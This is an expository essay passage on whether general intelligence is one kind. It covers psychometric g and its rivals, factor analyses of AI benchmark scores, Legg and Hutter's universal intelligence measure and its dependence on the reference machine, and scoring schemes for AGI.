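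Spearman also realised that careless measurement hides correlations, and he devised a correction for it. To test the correction, he had a man and a woman shoot repeatedly at the same sequence of bands on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52, while his own attempts correlated with each other at 0.74 and hers at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 gives 1.0, the expected value, since both aimed at the same bands. At a village school with 24 children, the same correction gave a correlation of about 1 between what the sensory tests had in common and what the ratings of intelligence had in common. He took this as evidence of a single "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)" behind all intellectual activity. The phrase "or group of Functions" is compatible with most of what his critics later said.

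The one-factor model didn't fit larger data sets. Similar tests usually have something in common beyond g, as Spearman had noticed with two Latin papers. Psychologists therefore added narrower abilities between g and the individual tests. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model made this arrangement standard and has since been borrowed for scoring AGI.

g also describes differences between people, so nobody can find it by examining one person. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no correlations and no g, however clever they all were.

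### Whether g causes anything

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that produces it. Few researchers dispute psychometric g. But general intelligence would resemble gold, whose atomic structure explains its other properties, only if psychological g existed too.

One argument that g has a real cause is that it predicts job performance, educational attainment and health, none of which the tests measure. Another is that g factors from separate sets of tests that appear to measure different abilities correlate with each other at more than 0.95. Some researchers, including the psychologist Arthur Jensen, have linked g to the speed or efficiency of the brain, and others to a network joining its frontal and parietal lobes.

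The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks that factor analysis provides no support for such a cause. He points out in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that when all the correlations among a set of tests are positive, there must mathematically be a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. He used a computer to generate random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and repeated this a thousand times. The first factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance on average, although no common cause had produced the correlations. He puts the usual figure for real intelligence tests at around a third, while Krakauer gives 40 to 60 per cent.

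Shalizi also analysed ten attributes of different car models. The first factor, roughly the size of the car, rose with price, engine size, weight, length and nearly everything else, and fell with fuel economy.

So the share of variance alone is poor evidence of a single cause. But he programmed the computer to generate only positive numbers, so his simulations don't explain why people's abilities correlate. Part of the explanation may be that test designers drop the tests that don't fit. In his first simulation, dropping the least typical test raised the factor's share from 56 to 68 per cent. Still, some of the correlation must come from the people tested, and that part needs another explanation.

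### Thomson's bonds

In 1914, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson found an explanation that does not require a general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small abilities, which he later called bonds. They are independent, so having one makes a person no more likely to have another. Each test draws on 500 of them at random, and a person's score is how many of those 500 they have.

Two such tests will have about 250 bonds in common. The variance of each score is proportional to the 500 bonds the test uses, and the covariance is proportional to the 250 shared bonds, so the expected correlation is 250/500 = 0.5. If one test draws on a fraction p₁ of the pool and another on a fraction p₂, the expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). For example, tests that use 80 per cent and 20 per cent of the bonds would have an expected correlation of 0.4.

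If people take ten tests that each use half the pool, the ten scores have a total variance of 10 on the common scale. The first principal component is the weighted combination of the scores that varies most from person to person, and its variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. It accounts for 55 per cent of the total, even though the mind contains 1,000 unrelated abilities and no general one. The check in step 5 would also succeed, because a loading of 0.71 on every test reproduces all the correlations.

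Thomson's model also explains why different sets of tests agree. If psychologists made two separate sets of twenty such tests, the total scores on the two sets would correlate at 0.95, because each set uses nearly all the bonds.

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived Thomson's bonds model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary reported that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, though they give very different accounts of how the brain works. Shalizi suggests a way to tell them apart in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010). If there are fewer factors than tests, people's scores without the noise would have to lie on a flat surface with few dimensions, whereas thousands of bonds impose no such limit. He leaves the idea for someone else to work out, and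 separating the scores from the noise would be difficult.

Gavan Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman. In Thomson's model any bond can contribute to any test, so Tredoux regards the bonds as general ability divided into pieces. He adds that √(p₁p₂) is simply the product of two loadings, and that Thomson never explains why some tests draw on more bonds than others. Hard problems also have steps that depend on each other, so something has to coordinate the work, and Tredoux thinks any account of general intelligence must include this coordination. He also reports older objections from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who thought the model unlikely given data on reaction times, and from Jensen, who thought it too vague to refute directly.

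Tredoux is right that an ability that might be needed for any test is already fairly general. But the models still differ on what varies between people. In Spearman's model it is one quantity, while in Thomson's it is a thousand, so two people with the same total could have only half their bonds in common, and "general intelligence" would be the name of a sum. The point about coordination is stronger, because a mind that could only add up its small abilities would make little progress on a long proof.

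### Abilities that help each other grow

Bartholomew and colleagues also discuss a third model, mutualism, which Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006. In this model, abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary can follow more explanations and so gets better at reasoning, and a child who reasons well can work out the meaning of more new words.

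In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural level plus a quarter of the other's final level. If the natural levels are unrelated and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 0.47. This is nearly as high as the correlation in Thomson's example, even though the two abilities here have no common cause and share no parts.

If mutualism is correct, general intelligence is probably a property-cluster kind, like a species, and its abilities occur together because they help one another. That would be enough for Reynolds, but not for anyone who hoped to find a single defining property, like the 79 protons that define gold.

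The three models differ on what should happen when someone changes one part of the mind. If g is a single cause, practicing a skill specific to one test will not change scores on the others, while anything that raises g will raise all the scores in proportion to their loadings. If Thomson is right, strengthening one bond will slightly raise scores on only the tests that use it. Under mutualism, the benefits of early teaching in one subject should gradually spread to the rest. These predictions are hard to test on people because nobody can strengthen one bond at a time and children learn from everything around them.

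Krakauer cites a 2003 study by Matzel and colleagues that found a general factor in mice, and a 2017 review of the same question across many species. Mice don't go to school, so schooling can't be the whole explanation. But the finding doesn't favour g as a cause over the other two models, because mice could also have bonds, or abilities that help each other grow.

### The general factor in AI models

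Since 2023 researchers have applied the same methods to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), examined 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. The hierarchy of abilities they had planned to test gave impossible results (negative variances) and a single factor fitted poorly, so they used a version with a general factor, a narrower one and three extra correlations. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac concluded that the models showed acquired knowledge (achievement) but little sign of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

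Later studies agree that there is a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one that accounts for almost 70 per cent, along with two weaker factors. Researchers agree less about how many other factors there are. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) notes that one earlier team found three factors and another found eight, and that the number depends on both the data and the rule for deciding which factors to keep.

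Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asks how the factor has changed over time. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to models released in late 2025. Developers rarely report every benchmark, so 58 per cent of the scores are missing. His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on each of five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science. The first principal component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in these scores, far more than in people's test scores.

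He then divides the models into periods. Because the science test is newer, the longest comparison uses the other four tests:

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets this as a rise and a fall. When every laboratory was building larger versions of the same design, the models differed mainly in how advanced they were. Later the laboratories specialised, for example in models that reason at length before answering, and a model's strength on one test predicted its strength on another less well.

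That is plausible, but the rise starts from three models and the fall ends with four. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would hold at least a third of the variance even if the tests had nothing in common. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't test the last figure statistically. The drop between the two middle periods has better support (on all five tests it is from 92 to 77 per cent, with seven models in each period), but rising scores may explain it. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent between those periods, and as models get close to full marks, the differences between them shrink and correlations tend to weaken.

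His other evidence of specialisation is that seven of the ten correlations between the five tests turn negative once he removes the first component. The average across all ten is −0.24. The negative correlations are mostly a mathematical result of removing the component. The five tests contribute about equally to it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above average on one test must be below average on others. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern among the pairs may still point to two groups of abilities, since competition mathematics and doctoral-level science stay positively correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53.

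Zhu used a larger and newer sample, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. It has 96 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, with scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work. The first component explains 79 per cent of the variance, and the standard comparison with random data supports only one factor. The tests and models differ from Krakauer's, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but the general factor was clearly still present in mid-2026.

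Zhu also tried to predict each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven tests. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the missing scores. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent, but the average did better with a different family of prediction methods. A general score for AI models can therefore predict something new, at least when that is a score on another benchmark.

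None of this shows that any of the models is generally intelligent. A group of weak models would have a strong general factor if some were slightly better than others at everything. There would be no general factor in a group of perfect models, because they would all get the same scores. Krakauer suggests that progress towards AGI should show up as a single component becoming dominant. By that standard, AI moved away from AGI in 2024 even though it improved on every test in the set. This is a good reason to distinguish g from breadth of ability.

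### Size, computing power and release date

AI models' test scores would probably show a general factor even if the models had nothing like general intelligence. A larger model trained with more computing power and more text gets better at predicting text of all kinds, including arithmetic, history, law and computer code, so its scores tend to rise on all tests together. If computing power explains half the variance on each of ten tests and nothing else connects them, every pair of tests will correlate at 0.5, and the first component will hold 55 per cent of the variance, as in Thomson's example. The general factor would then be a measure of size, as it was with the cars.

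Spearman had the same problem with age. Older children do better than younger ones at most things, so scores from children of different ages will show correlations that come only from growing up. Age can also hide correlations. In one of his groups, fine hearing correlated with intelligence at −0.39 before he removed the effect of age and at +0.41 afterwards. Release date has a similar effect on AI models' scores. In Krakauer's data, it explains 47 per cent of the variance in school arithmetic and 72 per cent in doctoral-level science. That would make the two tests correlate at 0.58 even if they had nothing else in common.

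Three researchers have tried to remove the effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, took the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 short reasoning and language tests and subtracted the score expected from each model's size. Krakauer and Zhu subtracted the trend over time.

| | Sample | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
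| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tests | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48, without size |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77%, without date |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 tests | First factor's share of the variance that tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6%, without date |

The general factor weakens each time but doesn't disappear. Zhu's result is also compatible with no weakening, since its margin of error runs from a drop of 33 points to a rise of 5.

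Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. When he included size in his statistical model, three factors with 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the common variance replaced a dominant factor with 72 per cent. But he had also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the way they flatten out near the top. With the rescaling alone, he got 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The split therefore seems to come almost entirely from the rescaling rather than from size.

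What remains after these adjustments could still have ordinary causes. Size and date don't measure the quality of the training data, and developers train on overlapping data and aim at the same well-known benchmarks. A laboratory with better data and more skilled engineers will tend to produce models that do better on everything.

If more computing power makes a model better at everything, then computing power is a shared cause of its scores, and size arguably isn't a distortion to remove. No one has established such a cause for human g. But a shared cause in training doesn't show that the trained model has a single general ability. Training might produce one capacity that the model uses for every task, or thousands of separate skills that all improve with more practice. The correlations would look the same in both cases, though in the second the model would resemble the mind as Thomson described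 it.

### The jade problem

If human and machine generality are both real but have different causes, the question of whether they are one kind is a version of an old dispute between the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Jaegwon Kim.

Fodor argued in 1974 that a category can be scientifically respectable even if its members have nothing physical in common. His example was money, which has included wampum, banknotes and cheques. Economists can still state laws about it, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. Fodor thought psychology was similar, so the same mental kind could exist in both neurons and silicon.

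Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade, which is a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A gemmologist who has measured a hundred pieces of jadeite will expect the next piece of jade to have a density of about 3.3 grams per cubic centimetre, but if it is nephrite, its density will be about 3.0. Kim argued that if pain is one physical state in people and a different one in Martians, findings about human pain may not apply to Martian pain. Psychology would then have two narrower kinds, both called pain.

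Fodor answered in 1997 that jade is a bad model for the mind. Nobody expects jadeite and nephrite to obey the same laws, but psychological generalisations seem to hold across creatures built in different ways, much as Gresham's law holds for both coins and paper money. He admitted that he found this puzzling. A functionalist would be less puzzled, since functionalists hold that having the same organisation makes two states the same.

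In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) applies Fodor's argument to AGI. He holds that general intelligence has requirements at several levels, from computation to law and economics, and that none reduces to another. He infers that no single advance in AI design could produce general intelligence. But this doesn't follow, because Fodor's argument is about explanation. No physicist could derive economics from the properties of metal, yet one invention, the coin press, changed both the metal and the economy. A single advance in AI design could likewise meet several requirements at once.

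Fodor and Kim agree that what matters is whether findings about one group carry over to the other. Researchers could check this for general intelligence by giving people and AI models the same large set of tests and comparing how the tests load on g in each group. In people, repeating digits backwards has a higher loading than repeating them forwards, apparently because it takes more mental manipulation. If the loadings came out in roughly the same order for models, a psychologist could use human results to predict which new tasks would be hard for a model. If the orders were unrelated, human and machine generality would look like jadeite and nephrite, two different minerals that are both called jade. The studies of AI models described above can't settle this, because they compare models with other models, mostly on benchmarks that no comparable group of people has taken.

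Matching loadings would not settle Thomson's question, since different mechanisms can produce the same correlations. To answer it, researchers would have to intervene, and Kearns suggests altering the circuits inside a network that are linked to particular abilities. Machines also allow experiments that nobody could do with children. A laboratory could train several hundred models of the same size, with the same computing power and in the same month, and vary only the mixture of data. If the general factor disappeared, differences in size and date had been producing it. If it remained, the laboratory could give some of the models extra training in one subject and measure how far the improvement spread, or disable small parts of the network one at a time. A part whose loss lowered every score in proportion to its loading would be a good candidate for a machine's g. If each part affected a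 different set of tests, the machine would have bonds, but finding out whether people are built the same way would require comparable evidence from brains.

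## Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence

A general factor depends on who took the tests and which tests they took. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without relying on either. Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier, and Hutter wanted to place humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one scale. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

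### The formula

In this framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The reward is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, two coins are tossed and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess. Chess, a maze or a job can take the same form, because the rewards determine the goal.

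An agent's score takes four steps:

1. Put the agent, π, in one environment, μ, and work out the total reward it can expect to collect there. Call this V. Legg and Hutter limit the rewards so that V always lies between 0 and 1.
2. Do the same for every computable environment, meaning every one that a program could simulate, including those that involve chance.
3. For each environment find K, its Kolmogorov complexity (the length in bits of its shortest program), and multiply V by 2^(−K).
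4. Add up the results.

In symbols, the universal intelligence of the agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers all computable environments. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

The weights can't all be equal, because the total over infinitely many environments would be infinite. Many other schemes would keep it finite, but Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as its first four terms, but its fifth is 58, which people who set intelligence tests would mark wrong. If simple environments have more weight, an agent that expects simple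 patterns will score better on average.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is advice about what to believe, which does not by itself show that a test should give simple worlds more weight. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, maintain in *From AGI to ASI* that the weighting follows from first principles in the mathematics of information and so is not arbitrary. The finding by Goldblum's team that real data are highly compressible supports some preference for simplicity, but not specifically halving the weight with each extra bit.

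The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and takes a fairly long program to describe. A basic learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, treats shorter programs as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in every case.

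AIXI would still be a bad driver at first. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth do better on Earth than universal AI, though they would do worse in unrelated environments. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high on their measure either, since much of the brain specialises in processing signals from the human senses. LeCun would agree, but Hassabis could answer that this shows only that people are not *universally* intelligent.

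Only rewards count towards the score. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", but it is closer to behaviourism than to functionalism, because an agent's internal organisation makes no difference to its score. They don't deny that consciousness or understanding exists, but they consider either relevant only if it affects performance.

### The machine behind K

The length of the shortest program depends on the machine that runs it. A universal machine can simulate any other machine, and there are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own code. A program that is short in one code may be long in another, so measuring K requires choosing one universal machine, called the reference machine.

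Suppose there are two buttons and two environments. "Repeat" rewards an agent for pressing the same button as last time, and "Switch" rewards it for changing. Agent A always presses the same button, so it gets V = 1 in Repeat and V = 0 in Switch. Agent B always alternates and gets the opposite results. Ignoring all other environments, the scores are:

| | K of Repeat | K of Switch | Score of A | Score of B |
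|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1 | 3 | 2^(−1) = 0.5 | 2^(−3) = 0.125 |
| Second machine | 3 | 1 | 2^(−3) = 0.125 | 2^(−1) = 0.5 |

A is four times as intelligent as B on the first machine, and the ratio is reversed on the second. Neither machine is faulty. They differ as two versions of Morse code might. Real Morse code uses a single dot for E and four signals for Q, but an inventor could have swapped them.

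A theorem appears to make the choice harmless. Any program for the first machine will run on the second if an interpreter, a program that simulates the first machine, comes before it. If the interpreter is c bits long, then for every x

K₂(x) ≤ K₁(x) + c

and c does not depend on x. The same holds in the other direction, perhaps with a different constant. For long strings this is almost as good as having no dependence at all. If a text needs ten million bits and the interpreter a thousand, the second machine adds at most a hundredth of one per cent. As *Law without law* (2017) describes, theorists take results of this kind as a reason to pick any universal machine and define everything by it.

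In the formula for intelligence, however, K is an exponent, so adding a constant of ten bits to K divides the weight by 1,024. If one environment's program gets ten bits longer while another's gets ten bits shorter, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of about a million. In the example with two buttons, two bits each way were enough to reverse the ranking. The constant is negligible only for environments with long programs, which have hardly any weight.

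Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines are simple. A few lines later, they nevertheless list objectivity among the measure's virtues, saying that the measure "does not depend on any subjective criteria".

### How far the choice can move the result

Eight years later, Hutter helped to show that the dependence has almost no limit. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", where the reward is always at its maximum, or to "hell", where it is always zero. If this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the total weight and all the others share the rest, the weighting is still universal, because every computable environment still has some weight. An agent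 that starts with the wrong action then scores less than 0.001, however well it does in the other environments, while an agent that starts with the right one scores more than 0.999, even if it does nothing afterwards. To give AIXI a score below 0.001, one only has to find out which action it would take first and make that action lead to hell.

AIXI also uses a reference machine to form its expectations, so a poor choice of machine can make it perform badly. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" machine, on which AIXI initially assigns a high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed routine. AIXI then follows the routine as long as it expects at least some small reward from it, so it never gets evidence that the prediction is wrong. With a bad enough routine, AIXI's score on an ordinary machine can be made arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. An agent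 that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the highest possible if the score is calculated on a suitable machine.

Pure prediction does not have this problem. A predictor that starts with a bad machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees the right answer after every forecast, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions making the agent explore more as a remedy. This helps the agent but not the measure, because the measure's weights are fixed.

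Another of Leike and Hutter's machines gives the same score to all agents that live for m steps. Every program for it begins with m bits that scramble the agent's first m actions, and all scramblings have the same weight, so the agent's choices make no difference on average. The no-free-lunch theorem, which the unequal weights had avoided, in effect applies again.

They also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards what it does at some point and punishes the alternative. So if two agents have different scores, the lower-scoring one must do better in some environment, and giving that environment enough weight will reverse the ranking.

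Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". They prove that machines with these effects exist, but not that switching between machines people would naturally choose changes which agents count as intelligent. But ruling out the machines with these effects requires a criterion for what makes a machine natural.

### The search for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols that the reference machine may have. Markus Müller proposed comparing machines through a process that moves at random from one to another, with moves more likely where the interpreter is short. Machines would be rated by how much time the process spends on each in the long run. But Leike and Hutter report that the process never settles into stable proportions.

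Hutter had considered admitting only machines that have a short interpreter on some agreed machine. One could also require the agreed machine to have a short interpreter on each admitted machine. But someone would still have to choose the agreed machine, and the restriction may not exclude much. A dogmatic machine that keeps AIXI to its routine whenever the routine's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum can simulate the ordinary machine with ten extra bits. The length of the interpreter that the ordinary machine needs to simulate the dogmatic one depends largely on the length of the routine's description, which is short for a routine like "do nothing".

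*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recasts the problem as choosing a code, on the grounds that people may find it easier to agree on a natural code than on a natural machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. The choice of reference machine would then rest on physics rather than convention. According to the same paper, Ray Solomonoff, who founded this approach to prediction, found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, which he thought a learner needs.

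*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) argues that the mistake is to treat intelligence as a property of software alone. Software acts on the world only through something that interprets it, and a suitable interpreter can make any software optimal by Legg and Hutter's measure. The paper calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought the pineal gland connected mind and body. The comparison is about separating software from its body, and does not imply that anyone thinks software is non-physical.

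Legg and Joel Veness tried the measure in practice in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), testing agents in environments produced by random programs for one simple machine. It was the first machine they had tried, and the results were qualitatively the same after minor changes to it. This is mildly encouraging, but using several machines with different designs would be a much harder test.

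### The Relativity of AGI

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes a similar argument about task distributions. Majumdar defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a task distribution, a way of scoring and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. An agent has to satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to reach a set score on all but a tolerated share of tasks, and others cover learning, robustness, using tools and obeying constraints. Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI that don't specify these things are "not false but undefined". That follows from the definition, but the theorems prove less than Majumdar claims.

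Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can count as AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof uses two distributions that each contain a single task, one that the agent does well and one that it does badly. A single task is a poor test of generality, and the proof doesn't show that two broad distributions would give different results. Another of Majumdar's theorems is that the lowest average score an agent can get under any distribution is its score on its worst task, so an agent that does well on every task in the family does well under every distribution. Somebody still has to choose the family, since no agent can do well on every computable task.

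The theorem requires a change in the distribution larger than the tolerated failure rate, although the abstract says that "arbitrarily small" changes can destroy AGI. Suppose an agent may fail 5 per cent of tasks and currently fails none. Replacing 1 per cent of the tasks with ones it can't do leaves it well within the limit. If it already fails 4 per cent, replacing slightly more than 1 per cent is enough to disqualify it. Only an agent exactly at the limit is vulnerable to arbitrarily small changes, and the same is true of any pass mark. The last step of a related proof about robustness works only if the tolerated failure rate is zero. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, an agent could get much worse on 3 per cent of the tasks and still pass.

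Majumdar's undecidability result uses Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar infers that no program can certify AGI, and that an AI system cannot certify itself. But Rice's theorem covers programs that may run for ever, while Majumdar's agents have to stay within a fixed budget. If the family of tasks is finite and every run has a time limit, an examiner can in principle run the agent on every task and calculate the score. Certification might still be undecidable for an infinite family, but that needs a separate proof.

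Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a certifier that gives the correct answer for every agent. A program could still certify some agents correctly and return "don't know" for the rest. Undecidability also wouldn't make AGI unreal. Every program either eventually stops or runs forever, even though no single program can determine which in every case.

### Units, speeds and price indexes

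A definition can be exact and still depend on a choice. Once a reference machine is chosen, every agent has exactly one value of Υ, even if nobody can calculate it. The metre is also an exact unit that people chose. Switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so it doesn't change which of two planks is longer.

Frames of reference are a better parallel, because changing the frame can reverse a ranking. To someone on a station platform, a seated passenger on a passing train moves faster than a tree beside the track, but to someone on the train, the tree moves faster. Speed is still a real quantity. Anyone who knows the train's velocity can convert velocities from one frame to the other, and both observers agree on how quickly the passenger approaches the tree.

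There is no such conversion for universal intelligence. On the first machine in the example above, agent A scores 0.5. A third agent, with V = 0.75 in Repeat and V = 1 in Switch, also scores 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5. On the second machine, A scores 0.125 and the third agent about 0.59. So an agent's score on one machine does not determine its score on another, even when both machines are fully known. Calculating the second score requires the agent's results in each environment.

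This makes Υ more like a price index. Prices are facts, but statisticians choose the basket of goods, and which of two cities is more expensive can depend on the basket. If the ranking is the same for all plausible baskets, it reflects a difference between the cities rather than the statisticians' choice. An agent's expected rewards are likewise facts that don't depend on the choice of reference machine. Researchers could find out how much that choice matters in practice by testing the same agents on environments from several very different machines.

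Genewein and colleagues now say that their use of the score is "not literal". They suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. Legg and Hutter had set out to define intelligence without reference to people, but their formula sets no threshold for general intelligence. To set one, they and their colleagues used people as the standard, placing AGI at roughly the level of the median person today.

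## A score for AGI in ten parts

Legg and Hutter needed people only to set a threshold, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole definition on them. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult". It measures this with a score from 0 to 100 per cent, where 100 per cent means AGI. Its 33 authors include the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the score.

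### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It has three levels, with the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists developed it through a century of factor analysis, and the designers of most major intelligence tests now follow it.

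Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 per cent of the score, and divided that share among narrower skills.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
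| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 5% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
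| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 58% |

The project's website lists GPT-5's score as 57 per cent, which differs from the paper's figure. The difference probably comes from working memory, where the paper's summary lists 5 per cent but the scores for the separate skills add up to 4.

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a November 2026 paper, still relied on the published figures. There seems to be no official score for any 2026 model. Anyone can produce an unofficial one, because the definition lists tasks rather than fixed questions, and graders can use whatever tests they think best. So two careful graders could give the same model different totals.

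### The choices behind the number

To produce a single percentage, Hendrycks and colleagues had to make five choices. They took the educated adult as their template, divided that adult's abilities into ten parts, gave the parts equal weight, combined them with a simple average and set the pass mark at 100 per cent.

The pass mark is stricter than the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree. The list includes calculus, the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and few graduates could manage all of it. If a typical graduate scored 80 per cent, a machine with the same abilities would match a well-educated adult but fall 20 points short of AGI.

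In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), including Shane Legg, object that existing schemes lack solid comparisons with human performance. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report what share of the adults each system beats on each ability. According to them, a system above the median on all ten of their abilities can match at least half the sample, but it might not be the same half each time. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all ten. If every pair of abilities correlated at 0.5, about one in eleven would be. So a system could beat the median person on every ability while most people could still beat it on at least one.

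The number of parts is also a choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes McGrew's table as having 16 broad abilities, six of which are sensory, motor or specialised. Hendrycks and colleagues left out the physical ones to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. They also merged two kinds of speed and split McGrew's single ability for long-term memory into storage and retrieval. More recent versions of the theory make that split too. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five domains and scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1.

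Burnell and colleagues also list ten abilities, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed in their score, so the same model could get closer to AGI by running on a faster chip.

Any set of weights, including equal ones, expresses a view about what matters. Doubling the weight of general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would raise GPT-5's score from 58 to 67 per cent. Doubling the weight of the three kinds of memory instead would lower it to 52. The weights inside each ability aren't equal, and some are odd. The quality of synthesised voice is worth 3 per cent, while planning is worth 1. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that putting two scores on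 the same scale doesn't make their units comparable. Nothing shows that one more point in mathematics is as large an improvement as one more point in hearing.

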